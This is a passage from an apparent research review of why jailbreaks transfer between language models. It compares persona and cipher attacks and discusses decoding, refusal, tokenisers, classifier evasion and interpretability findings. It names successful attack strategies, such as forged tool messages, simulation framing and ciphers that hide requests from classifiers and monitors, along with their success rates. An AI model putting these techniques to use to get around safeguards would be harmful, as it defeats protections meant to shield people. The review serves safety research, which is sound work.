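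A model can also be easier to attack directly than others but less vulnerable to transferred attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the weakest model in the live competition, where 8.5% of attempts on it succeeded. In the replay, 45% of attacks on it succeeded, a lower rate than on Qwen3 VL 235B or Nova 1 Premier. People who could adjust their attacks to Gemini's responses evidently found weaknesses that attacks developed on other models often missed.

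### Templates that spread

Some attacks in the competitions were almost identical apart from the task. Dziemian and colleagues looked for groups of successful attacks with very similar wording and found five that covered at least three scenarios each. The largest group contained 63 attacks, all by one participant, that told the agent it was inside a simulation. This is a familiar kind of semantic attack, since the simulation is a fictional frame. Together, the 63 attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, though individual attacks may not have worked on all nine.

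The organisers of the 2025 competition tested one template in a more controlled way, changing only the harmful task. It caused violations in 58% of tasks on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 33% on Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B. The template transferred to all five models but worked best on the three from Google.

When Dziemian and colleagues sorted the replayed attacks from the later competition by strategy, the three most successful strategies all imitated the format of something the agent would normally trust, such as an earlier message or a command to one of its tools. Each succeeded about 30% of the time, more often than fictional frames did. Imitating the model's own reasoning had been the most successful strategy in the live competition, but it succeeded 27% of the time in the replay. The researchers suggest that the expected format for reasoning may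 differ between models.

These strategies are hard to classify as either semantic or encoding attacks, because a forged message is readable but works partly because of its format. Chat models and agents share many formatting conventions, and an attack that exploits a shared convention can transfer for that reason alone. The attack may fail on a model with different conventions, even if that model understands the words in the same way.

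### Public jailbreaks on newer models

Trying public jailbreaks on a new model is another test of transfer, because people wrote most of them for earlier models. CAISI did this with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It sent each model it tested 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, then repeated them using whichever of 30 public jailbreaks was most effective on that model.

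GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests with or without a jailbreak. The best jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed, which resembles the jailbreak tax that Nikolić and colleagues measured. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, but jailbreaks often made those answers less detailed too. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was potentially more robust to jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested.

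Earlier results for the Chinese company DeepSeek were worse. After CAISI's 2025 tests, TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that public jailbreak prompts got harmful answers from DeepSeek's models. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), even the most secure model was on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert it from the user's task.

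An exact prompt can transfer from one generation of models to the next. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that a public jailbreak written for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor still worked on the newer model in May 2026 without any changes. Across all the paper's tests, attackers with little skill got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 are both large, capable Chinese models released within months of each other. Their different results suggest that a developer's safety training can strongly affect whether public jailbreaks transfer. The comparison is loose, though, because the two groups of testers used different requests and jailbreaks.

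A difference in setup also complicates CAISI's comparison between Chinese and American models. CAISI tested the American models with the protections that ordinary users encounter, including any separate classifiers the developer had set up to block dangerous material, but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers. If a classifier blocks a jailbreak, the attack fails to transfer to the product, but the model underneath might have complied, so the failure isn't evidence about the model's representations.

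Newer models can resist attacks that still work on their predecessors. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that attacks from OpenAI's automated red-teaming model succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones. In the competition replay, attacks succeeded 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of these attacks had been tuned to Gemini 2.5 Pro, but none to Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't in the competition. That would account for part of the difference.

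These tests don't show whether personas still transfer better than ciphers on the newest models. CAISI selected the best of 30 jailbreaks for each model and reported the result without grouping the jailbreaks into families, so the best one might have been a persona for one model and an encoded request for another. The tests also date from mid-2026 or earlier, before the release of the strongest models available at the end of that year.

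### Copying a prompt and reusing a technique

Most of these figures are for exact prompts or templates. The techniques behind them can transfer much further, as Berezin and colleagues found with encodings. The difference matters most when an attacker moves from a weak model to a resistant one. In *TreeTeaming* (2026), which tested models that accept images as well as text, fixed attacks from weaker models failed on more robust ones, but new attacks built with the same strategies often succeeded. Both approaches worked more than 96% of the time when transferred from stronger to weaker models.

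Two other studies of automated attacks had similar results. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), a system learned which tactics to combine by attacking Llama 3. When it then attacked Mistral, it was 86% to 98% as successful as a system trained on Mistral. In *Genesis* (2025), strategies learned by attacking web agents built on one language model stayed effective against agents built on others.

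These percentages aren't comparable with the transfer rates from the competitions. The 98% for Mistral is the ratio of two success rates, 55.5% to 56.7%, so almost half of the attacks still failed. Reusing a technique also involves generating new prompts for the new target, and some of those might have worked without anything learned on the source model. Both studies therefore included a baseline without the learned strategies, and the systems that had them did better. On Mistral, the baseline succeeded 25.2% of the time.

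Tests on much weaker models can overstate how well jailbreaks transfer. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) generated 30,000 jailbreak prompts on three large models and tried them on six models with between 125 million and one billion parameters. They used PAIR and two automated search methods, one of which produces optimised suffixes. One of the small models, OPT-125M, is a base model with no safety training, so a harmful answer from it doesn't show that the jailbreak overcame a refusal. The study also sampled up to 35 responses to each prompt from the small models but only one from the large models, which made successes easier to find on the small ones.

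## Why does an encoding attack work on one model and fail on the next?

For an encoding attack to get harmful help from a model, three things have to happen. The model must work out what the encoded request means, it must answer instead of refusing, and the answer must be good enough to use. An attack can therefore fail on two models for unrelated reasons. The chance of success is roughly a product of three probabilities:

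success = decoding × compliance × usefulness

Decoding is the chance that the model works out the request. Compliance is the chance that it answers a request it has decoded, which is high when safety training doesn't respond to the decoded meaning. Usefulness is the chance that such an answer really helps. Here are three invented models facing the same cipher:

| Model | Decoding | Compliance | Usefulness | Success |
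|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.045 |
| Middling | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.486 |
| Strong and well trained to refuse | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.047 |

The cipher attack succeeds about 50% of the time on the middling model and about 5% of the time on the weak and strong models. The weak and strong models look equally safe, but if the weak model learned to decode the cipher 90% of the time and nothing else changed, the attack's success rate on it would rise to about 41%. The strong model already decodes the cipher almost perfectly, so the attack's low success rate on it depends on the model's refusals.

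Prompts in the same cipher vary in difficulty, but the formula treats them as equally hard. *CipherBank* (2025), a test of how well models decrypt text, reports that most models did worse on longer passages. GPT-4o's score fell from 9.5% on short texts to 4.5% on long ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at about 48%. A cipher prompt that has already worked on one model is probably easier than average, so it should transfer somewhat more often than we would expect from the averages in the table.

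Persona prompts avoid the decoding problem because almost any chat model can read them. This alone could make them transfer more often than ciphers. Even if each model complied with both kinds of attack equally often and gave equally useful answers, ciphers would still fail on the models that couldn't read them.

### Two ways for safety training to fail

The two failures that Wei and colleagues proposed fit this formula. Under mismatched generalisation, their main explanation for encoding attacks, the model is likely both to decode the request and to comply with it. Under competing objectives, their explanation for personas, the model can readily understand the request, and the prompt itself makes compliance more likely.

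The researchers' evidence for competing objectives came from small changes to the prompts. One attack told GPT-4 to open its answer with an agreeable phrase, and GPT-4 answered 22% of the 32 harmful requests. It answered 6% when a neutral greeting replaced the phrase. Another attack set rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal. It succeeded on 25% of requests, but on none when the researchers reversed the rules. The effect therefore depended on the content of the instructions, not just on the extra text.

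"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" tests mismatched generalisation by varying which part of the exchange is in base64. GPT-4 answered 9% of requests when only the request was encoded, 6% when only the answer had to be, and 34% when both were. The paper suggests that the words a model has already written affect whether it refuses, and that a model writing in base64 is further from the situations in which it learned to refuse.

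Compliance can differ between models as sharply for personas as for ciphers. The AIM persona worked on 75% of requests with GPT-4 and on none with Anthropic's Claude v1.3. No role-play attack worked on Claude v1.3, and Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. Base64 worked on 38% of requests with Claude v1.3, slightly more than with GPT-4. The cipher transferred better than the persona between these two models because both models could read base64, and only Anthropic seems to have trained its model thoroughly against role-play.

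*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that safety training tends to overfit to patterns in its own data, and sets out to test this by combining attack techniques that a model resists when each is used alone. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the explanation based on the two failures a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons safeguards fail are "insufficiently understood".

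Mismatched generalisation is hard to test as an explanation because developers rarely publish their safety training data. If an encoding attack works, we can say that the data didn't cover that encoding, and if the model refuses, we can say that it did. Researchers can test the explanation only if they know what the training included or can measure decoding and refusal separately.

### Which ciphers can a model read?

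Models decode common ciphers best. In *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash to decode harmless sentences in ten ciphers. The two models succeeded 45% of the time on average with well-known ciphers such as base64 and ROT13, 25% with less common ones, and 16% with ones the researchers had designed. Base64 was the easiest, at 61%.

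The researchers also replaced the sentences with random characters before encoding them, and accuracy fell by about 23 percentage points on average. Random text should be no harder to decode by rule alone, so the models seem to decode part of the text and guess the rest from what makes sense in English.

*Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) found large differences in how well models read the same cipher. With a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded 99% of harmless texts exactly, GPT-4o 90% and Gemini 1.5 Pro only 4%. All five models tested failed almost completely on the Bacon cipher, which writes each letter as a sequence built from only two symbols. The paper concluded that models can read only the ciphers that appear in their pretraining text.

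That conclusion is probably too strong. Handa and colleagues also tried a code of their own that replaced some words with others, and they included the key in the prompt. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and two Llama models decoded between 82% and 98% of the requests. Llama 3.1 8B decoded 90%, but none of the same requests in base64. Evidently a model can follow an unfamiliar code if the prompt explains it and the steps are simple. Neither study could inspect the closed models' pretraining data, so both inferred what was common in it from what is common on the internet.

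Recent models still fail on some tasks when text is in an unfamiliar cipher and they have no key. *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026) tested whether models could identify 127 languages before and after encipherment. Gemma 4's success rate fell from 64% to zero, and Qwen3.6's from 58% to below 1%. GPT-5.6 Luna still named 3% to 4% of the enciphered languages, all of them well-known European ones. Identifying an enciphered language is harder than reading enciphered English, but the few successes were again in languages with plentiful training text.

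Some attacks also ask for the answer in cipher, so the model has to write the cipher as well as read it. Gross, Kaya and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Cipher-Following in Large Language Models via Activation Analysis*, asked four models to write 15 common words in various ciphers. Each model tried every word twice per cipher, once from the English word and once from a definition, for a total of 30 attempts. Only exact answers counted.

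Gemma 2 9B wrote 16 of the 30 correctly in base64 and none in a Caesar cipher. Qwen 3 8B wrote one correctly in base64 and 12 in a Caesar cipher. Llama 3.1 8B got none right in either, although Llama and Gemma were often wrong by only one or two characters. GPT-5, the largest model, made almost no mistakes. An attack that asks for answers in base64 would therefore have a chance of getting legible text from Gemma but almost none from Qwen, and the reverse would be true of a Caesar cipher. The attack's usefulness would differ between the two models even if both understood the request and were equally willing to answer.

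### What tokenisers add

A language model receives text as tokens rather than letters. A program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens from a fixed list, and different developers use different lists. Common English words usually have their own token, but an enciphered word normally doesn't, so the tokeniser breaks it into fragments that have no meaning by themselves. Two tokenisers may break the same word in different places.

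Base64 adds a further complication because it encodes characters in groups of three, so a word's encoding depends on its position in the text. The word "bread" on its own becomes YnJlYWQ=, but at the end of "How do I bake bread?" its letters are encoded within the string BicmVhZD8=. A model therefore has to recognise several encoded spellings of each word, each split into tokens in a way that depends on the model's tokeniser.

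Some ciphers also make the text much longer. Maskey and colleagues report that the Bacon cipher multiplied the number of tokens by almost eight. They give this and the cipher's rarity in pretraining text as reasons that models fail on it, even though it is simple. Handa and colleagues note that people can read upside-down letters or reversed words without much trouble, but the tokens are quite different from those of the original text.

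The invented word code may have been easy because it replaces whole words with other whole words, so decoding it doesn't require working out which letters a token contains. The key in the prompt helped too, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

Tokenisers can't account for all the differences between models. In tests by Handa and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B decoded 78% of the base64 requests and Llama 3.1 8B decoded none, though both use the same tokeniser. A direct test of the tokeniser's effect would be to train two models that differ only in their tokeniser and compare which cipher prompts work on each. None of these studies did that, so it is unknown how much tokenisers affect transfer.

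### Separating decoding from refusal

Wei and colleagues labelled each response by hand as an on-topic answer, a refusal or unclear. A response was unclear if the model had misunderstood the request or wandered off the subject, so the last column below is a rough measure of failed decoding:

| Cipher and model | On-topic answer | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base64, GPT-4 | 34% | 66% | 0% |
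| Base64, Claude v1.3 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Base64, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3% | 6% | 91% |
| ROT13, GPT-4 | 16% | 22% | 62% |
| ROT13, Claude v1.3 | 3% | 6% | 91% |

Of the three models, GPT-3.5 Turbo was the least vulnerable to base64 attacks, but only because it couldn't follow the requests. It also failed on a harmless request in base64. On GPT-4, ROT13 worked about half as often as base64, apparently because the model had more trouble decoding it. Leaving out unclear responses, GPT-4 answered 5 of 12 requests in ROT13 and 11 of 32 in base64. These samples are too small to show that it was more willing to answer in ROT13, but there is no sign that it was less willing.

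Handa and colleagues measured decoding directly and set it beside attack success, using 50 harmful requests. They also added a sentence to each request that nudged the model towards a detailed answer. The last column shows how often this sentence worked with no cipher at all:

| Model | Decoded the base64 request exactly | Harmful answer with base64 | Harmful answer without a cipher |
|---|---|---|---|
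| GPT-4o | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 86% | 46% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78% | 44% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 16% | 66% |

The pattern resembles the invented example. GPT-4o decoded every request but answered few, Llama 3.1 8B decoded none, and the two models in between were the most vulnerable. The column without a cipher changes the interpretation, however. Base64 made Gemini 1.5 Flash much more likely to answer, made no real difference to Llama 3.1 70B, and stopped Llama 3.1 8B from answering requests that it would usually have answered if they had been written in plain English. Base64 therefore overcame refusals on Gemini but not on the larger Llama, although the 46% and 44% alone would suggest that it transfers well between them.

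Exact decoding is too strict a measure of whether a model has understood a request, because a model can answer a request it has only partly decoded. Handa and colleagues attribute cases like Llama 3.1 8B's 16% to this partial decoding, in which the model recovers enough words to guess the rest. On another simple cipher, Gemini 1.5 Flash decoded only 8% of requests exactly but gave harmful answers to 66%. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) also reports that GPT models often produced text close to the original without getting it exactly right. The added sentence may also have helped, if it was in plain English and hinted at the subject.

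The invented word code shows differences in compliance more clearly, because all four models could read it. Decoding rates varied only from 82% to 98%, but the rate of harmful answers ranged from 40% on GPT-4o to 88% on Llama 3.1 8B. Most of that difference must come from how readily each model refuses. The results give little information about how useful the answers were, because the judge only classed each one as safe or unsafe.

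Maskey and colleagues asked the models only to decode the texts, so refusals would show up as lower accuracy on harmful texts than on harmless ones. With the Caesar cipher, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of exact decoding fell from 99% on harmless texts to 64% on harmful requests. A second score, which gives credit for partly correct text, fell by the same amount. This suggests that Claude usually either decoded a harmful request in full or declined to decode it.

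GPT-4o's exact decoding fell from 90% to 76%, but its partial-credit score fell only from 0.98 to 0.95, which looks more like small copying errors than refusal. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored close to zero on both kinds of text. The three models differ in whether they can decode the cipher and in whether their safety training responds to the decoded text. However, the harmful and harmless texts weren't matched for length or subject, so some of the gaps may have other causes. A model that decodes a harmful request might still refuse to answer it.

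The most direct attempt to control for comprehension is *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, in which Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) compared attacks sent as one message with the same attacks split over several. All the requests used a word code, and some also told the model to answer in a Caesar cipher. The researchers read 382 test cases on eight models and labelled whether each attack had worked and whether the model had understood the question. We can divide the success rate for all prompts by the rate for understood prompts to estimate how many the models understood:

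| Messages and form of answer | Success, all prompts | Success, understood prompts | Estimated share understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message, answer in cipher | 20.2% | 38.6% | 52% |
| One message, plain answer | 21.7% | 22.9% | 95% |
| Several messages, answer in cipher | 23.7% | 54.1% | 44% |
| Several messages, plain answer | 24.5% | 26.7% | 92% |

Over all prompts, asking for a ciphered answer seems to make no difference. Among the prompts that the models understood, it made the attack 1.7 times as likely to succeed with one message and twice as likely with several. But the cipher also cut the share of understood prompts roughly in half, which offset the gain. A model that handles the cipher easily would comply more often without understanding fewer prompts.

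The control is imperfect because Gibbs and colleagues had to judge understanding from the response. They counted every refusal as understood, but a model can refuse a request it hasn't decoded. They also counted garbled text as not understood, even though the model may have understood the question and only failed to write its answer in the cipher. Stronger models probably also account for a larger share of the understood prompts, since Claude 3 Opus understood 93.5% of the single-message attacks and GPT-3.5 understood 25%. The doubling is therefore a rough estimate, and it applies to ciphered answers rather than ciphered requests.

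Giving a model more help with decoding doesn't necessarily make an attack stronger. The best amount of help varied between models, which Berezin and colleagues attribute to a balance between how well a model can decode and how sensitive its safeguards are.

### When does a model recognise a hidden request?

Compliance depends on whether safety training responds to the decoded meaning, but a model can write out a hidden word without first representing its meaning. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku was given a few innocent words whose initials spelled the name of a weapon and was asked how to make one. The model wrote the weapon's name, gave a sentence of information and then refused to continue.

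The researchers used a method that breaks a model's activity into features, patterns that tend to correspond to recognisable concepts, and maps how the features influence one another and the output. They found that separate pathways each extracted one initial and made the matching letter more likely. The model never combined these letters into the concept of the weapon before writing its name, which it sometimes misspelled. Until it had written the name, its safety training had no decoded meaning to respond to.

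The model didn't refuse right after writing the weapon's name either. Features linked to harmful requests were only weakly active, apparently because the model had not yet connected the weapon with the instruction to explain how to make something. To test this, the researchers artificially activated a feature for making the weapon just as the model wrote the weapon's name, which could make the model refuse immediately. Activating features for the weapon in general never raised the chance of refusal above 6%.

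The missing connection formed once the model began its answer by restating the request. By then it was mid-sentence, and the pressure to finish the sentence grammatically competed with the tendency to refuse. The model refused at the start of the next sentence.

This result comes from one prompt on one model, and the method leaves out part of the computation. The researchers expect different jailbreaks to work through different mechanisms. Still, the result shows that accurate decoding, which Handa and Maskey and their colleagues measured, doesn't guarantee that the model recognised the request in time to refuse.

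Other ciphers seem to produce an internal representation of the hidden word earlier. Gross and colleagues looked at what small models would have predicted if they had stopped at an intermediate layer. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote an English word in cipher, the plain word appeared at about layer 22 to 24 of 32, and the enciphered letters appeared only in the last two layers. When the models translated from cipher into English, they produced the whole word at once instead of letter by letter. With base64, however, the plain English word never appeared in Gemma 2 9B.

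*ICL CIPHERS* (2025) reports more evidence of internal decoding. On tasks rewritten with substitution ciphers, six models did slightly but consistently better when the substitution was reversible than when it wasn't. These experiments used harmless material, so they don't show whether earlier recognition leads to more refusals. If it does, two models could decode a cipher equally accurately but differ in compliance because one recognises the hidden request sooner.

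A model may also refuse because of how a request looks. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary results, researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a harmless question, how to detect the weapon. The model answered when they wrote the weapon's name normally or hid it in initials. When they put spaces between the letters, it refused and wrongly implied that they had asked how to make the weapon. The researchers speculate that spaced-out letters resemble jailbreaks from the model's safety training, but they couldn't trace the cause.

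Refusals of this kind make tests of encoding attacks harder to interpret. Gibbs and colleagues would have counted the reply to the spaced-out question as a sign of understanding. A model that refuses anything in an unfamiliar format will resist a cipher attack whether or not it can decode the request, but it will also refuse harmless requests in such formats. Claude v1.3 also refused a harmless request when Wei and colleagues placed it inside a role-play jailbreak. It may have resisted those personas because it recognised the format of the attack, in which case its resistance doesn't show how it would respond to a persona it had never seen.

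## Do encoding attacks stay model-specific as models grow more capable?

If encoding attacks fail to transfer mainly because some models can't decode them, they should become less model-specific as models improve. More models would be able to decode each cipher, so an attack that uses it would work on more of them. Developers could prevent this by training their models to refuse encoded requests. If they all did, the attack would also stop being model-specific, because it would fail on every model.

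The most detailed evidence on whether stronger models can decode more ciphers comes from Anthropic. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much ability Claude models lose when a question is asked through a jailbreak.

### What stronger models can read

The researchers collected 28 jailbreaks. Fifteen came from Anthropic's bug bounty, which invites outsiders to report weaknesses. Another five came from expert red-teamers at the British and American government institutes, and eight came from published sources. Nineteen use a cipher, and nine of those also include a persona or injected instructions. The rest rely on methods such as role-play, injected instructions and optimised strings.

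Zhu and colleagues applied the jailbreaks to five sets of harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology, which stood in for harmful ones. They tried ten ways of posing each task and kept the best score, because an attacker would also look for the wording that works best. These are the averages over the five sets:

| Model | Accuracy without a jailbreak | Average accuracy under the 28 jailbreaks | Points lost |
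|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 20.4 |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 16.0 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 12.8 |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 9.2 |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 8.9 |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.1 |

The average loss of accuracy fell from 33.1% on Haiku 4.5 to 7.7% on Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking, which lets the model reason at length before it answers. Both figures are shares of normal accuracy, which is how Nikolić and colleagues defined the jailbreak tax.

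Jailbreaks that used role-play or injected instructions reduced Haiku 4.5's accuracy considerably, but the loss was generally below 10% for Sonnet 4 and more capable models. The loss from complex ciphers shrank more slowly as models improved. Base64 and Morse code barely reduced the strongest models' accuracy, but a few ciphers remained hard for every model.

To find out why, the researchers examined transcripts from one set of questions for Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 could read four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. Across the transcripts, success at decoding correlated strongly with precision on the task (r = 0.793), so decoding statistically accounts for about 63% of the variation in precision. Some of this correlation may reflect general ability, because Opus 4.5 is better than Haiku 4.5 at both decoding and science.

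Long encodings also reduced accuracy more than short ones. The number of tokens that a jailbreak added to the question predicted the loss of accuracy fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.69 across all the jailbreaks and 0.59 among the ciphers alone. How improbable the text was according to a language model made no detectable difference. Maskey and colleagues had blamed both the length of enciphered text and the rarity of some ciphers in pretraining data. For these newer models, length seems to matter more, although a text's improbability is only a rough guide to how often a model has seen its cipher.

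Stronger Claude models lost the same share of accuracy as weaker ones, or less, on nearly every jailbreak. This suggests their abilities are roughly nested, so a stronger model can read almost any cipher a weaker one can. If so, differences in decoding would stop an attack from transferring from a strong model to a weak one, but not the other way round. As models improve, the ciphers that only the stronger ones can read would become harder.

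The nesting may not hold between models from different developers. Gross and colleagues found that Gemma wrote base64 better than Qwen, while Qwen was better at a Caesar cipher. They tested small models, and Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude, so neither study shows whether equally strong models from different companies can read the same ciphers.

### Reading a request and answering it

None of these figures is a rate of refusal or transfer. Zhu and colleagues' measure of lost accuracy doesn't include success at getting past safeguards, so Opus 4.5 might answer every harmless question in a given cipher and refuse every harmful one. The measure can also understate a model's ability, because it counts correct answers over the whole set of questions. If a model refused a harmless question because the format looked suspicious, the refusal would count as lost ability.

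The study does show that failing to decode an encoded prompt protects strong models much less than weak ones. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not count on jailbreaks making a model's answers worse when they argue that it is safe to release.

Longer tasks may be an exception. In a preliminary test, the researchers gave biology research tasks to an agent built on a version of Opus 4.6 trained to help without refusing. The agent tended to decode its instructions once and then work in plain text, which a monitor could read and block. When the researchers told it to keep using the cipher, it still slipped into plain text in a quarter to three-quarters of its turns, depending on the cipher. Nine jailbreaks, five of them ciphers, reduced the agent's score by 40% on average, while they reduced the same model's score on the multiple-choice questions by 8% to 15%.

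The loss also varied widely between ciphers that are equally easy to look up, at 1.7% for ROT13 and 60.7% for Morse code. A model may therefore be able to read a cipher but not carry out long tasks in it. Earlier research that Zhu and colleagues cite also found that models reasoned poorly in ciphers they could translate accurately. Even if all leading models learn to decode the same ciphers, encoding attacks on agents could still succeed only against models that can also carry out tasks in those ciphers.

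### Why expert attackers use ciphers

Of the 20 jailbreaks that came from the bug bounty and the government red-teamers, 14 use ciphers. This is surprising if ciphers transfer badly and make answers worse, but these attackers also had to get past classifiers, separate systems that some developers add to check the user's message and the model's answer and block harmful exchanges. A persona prompt may get the model to comply, but it usually leaves the subject of the request visible to the classifier. A cipher can hide the subject from a classifier that is worse than the model at decoding it. Partly for this reason, Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 that a safeguard needs to be as capable as the model it protects.

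The popularity of ciphers among experts is therefore weak evidence that ciphers overcome a model's own refusals better than personas do. The collection also isn't a random sample of what experts try, because the researchers chose it to cover a broad range of techniques.

Zhu and colleagues combined the 28 jailbreaks with 25 harmful biology requests and ran the resulting exchanges through Anthropic's latest classifier. Most of the jailbreaks no longer get past the classifier, which blocked nearly all of their exchanges. Some complex ciphers got between 52% and 92% of exchanges through, but they also reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. The most successful attack left the question readable and used text found by automated search to mislead the classifier. It got at least 92% of exchanges through and reduced accuracy by less than 5%.

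An exchange can get past the classifier without giving the attacker harmful help. If the model refuses or replies with nonsense, there may be nothing for the classifier to block, so the figures for complex ciphers could include failed attacks.

Classifiers also make transfer harder to measure. The automated attack succeeded on all three models that Anthropic protects with classifiers, but the researchers scored every exchange with the same classifier. An attack that fools a shared classifier can work across a company's products whether or not the underlying models have similar representations.

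### Do newer models refuse encoded requests?

Handa and colleagues suggest that developers have probably added common ciphers such as base64 to the safety training of newer models, but they didn't measure this. GPT-4o's low rate of harmful answers to the base64 requests it could read is consistent with their explanation, but the model might equally have learned to refuse harmful meaning in any form.

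A comparison of models from 2024 gives a mixed picture. Huang, Li and Tang (2024), in *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, tried 11 previously published encoding attacks on 320 harmful requests and counted a success if any of the 11 worked:

| Model | Requests on which at least one known encoding worked |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 39.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 27.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.9% |
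| GPT-4o mini | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o | 28.1% |

The more capable Claude models were more resistant, but the more capable of the two GPT models was less resistant. Human reviewers removed vague or factually wrong answers, so a weak model that understood a request but answered it badly would look safe. This might explain the low figure for GPT-4o mini. Capability and safety training improved together in the later Claude models, so the results can't show which one made them more resistant.

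An online summary of the ICLR paper by Angell et al. reports that larger models were less susceptible to ciphers. It gives no figures, and Angell et al. don't mention model size in their abstract, so this is weak evidence. If the claim is right, it applies to familiar methods such as ROT13 and dropped vowels, on models with at most 70 billion parameters. It would also count slightly against the view that a model's ability to decode ciphers fully explains its susceptibility to them. On that view, the smallest of the 20 models, with half a billion parameters, should be the hardest to attack with ciphers because it should be the worst at reading them.

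Other kinds of attack may also weaken as models improve. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models and forecast that an attacker of fixed ability will become less effective as its targets grow more capable. The forecast covers automated red-teaming in general, so it doesn't show whether ciphers lose their effect faster than personas. But it does mean that if ciphers become less successful, that wouldn't by itself be evidence of training against them specifically.

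It is harder to establish how well the strongest models of late 2026 resist encodings. The success rates for known encodings come from 2024 models, and the 2026 figures from Zhu and colleagues cover lost ability and evasion of a classifier. Developers could fill the gap by reporting refusals separately for plain requests, personas, common ciphers and unfamiliar ones.

### A rise and then a fall

Handa and colleagues concluded that better reasoning makes models more vulnerable to new ciphers, because the models can follow the decoding instructions. Huang and colleagues found that susceptibility to encodings taught within the prompt depended on model scale. Stronger models were generally more susceptible, and encodings of moderate difficulty worked best.

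These findings are compatible with growing resistance to common ciphers if an encoding attack becomes more successful as models learn to read the cipher, and less successful once they learn to refuse what they read. The peak would come later for harder ciphers. In this invented example, success is simply decoding multiplied by compliance, on the assumption that all the answers are equally useful:

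| Model | Common cipher: decoding × compliance | Success | Unfamiliar cipher: decoding × compliance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.50 × 0.80 | 40% | 0.02 × 0.90 | 2% |
| Middle | 0.95 × 0.40 | 38% | 0.40 × 0.80 | 32% |
| New | 1.00 × 0.05 | 5% | 0.90 × 0.60 | 54% |

The newer models resist the common cipher better than the old model does but are more vulnerable to the unfamiliar one, so testing only one cipher can't show whether newer models are safer against encoding attacks in general. The choice of models also affects how well the unfamiliar cipher appears to transfer. It hardly works on the old model but works on both newer ones, so it would seem highly model-specific in a comparison that included the old model and much less so in one that didn't.

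This account fits the published results, but it could fit almost any results unless researchers measure decoding and refusal separately, using the same ciphers on several generations of models.

The fall also isn't guaranteed, because it depends on whether safety training on common ciphers extends to unfamiliar ones. If models learn only to recognise particular formats, attackers can switch to new ciphers as models become able to read them. Training that teaches models to respond to the decoded meaning should also protect them against untried ciphers. Zhu and colleagues found that stronger models decode more ciphers, which makes it more important to know what models learn from this training, but their experiments don't test that.

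Better decoding wouldn't remove every difference between models. Chang and colleagues compared twelve of their small models on 3,212 prompts. They found that 4.7% of the prompts broke every model at least 90% of the time, and another 6.7% broke no model more than 10% of the time. For the remaining 89%, the result depended on the model, on chance or on both. The researchers didn't report results for encodings separately. But their models were the same size and shared the same safety data, so such differences could persist even between models that decode every cipher equally well.

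## Do the two kinds of attack switch off refusal in the same way inside a model?

A model that can read a cipher may still refuse the request it has decoded. Researchers with access to a model's weights can examine how its internal activity differs when it refuses and when it complies. If personas and ciphers prevent refusal through the same mechanism, the difference in how well they transfer must come from something else, such as models' ability to decode the cipher. If the mechanisms differ, models may share one but not the other.

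### How researchers find a refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared models' activations on harmful and harmless requests. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, used the same method with 300 requests of each kind. They recorded the activations at one layer and one token position, averaged them for each set, and took the difference:

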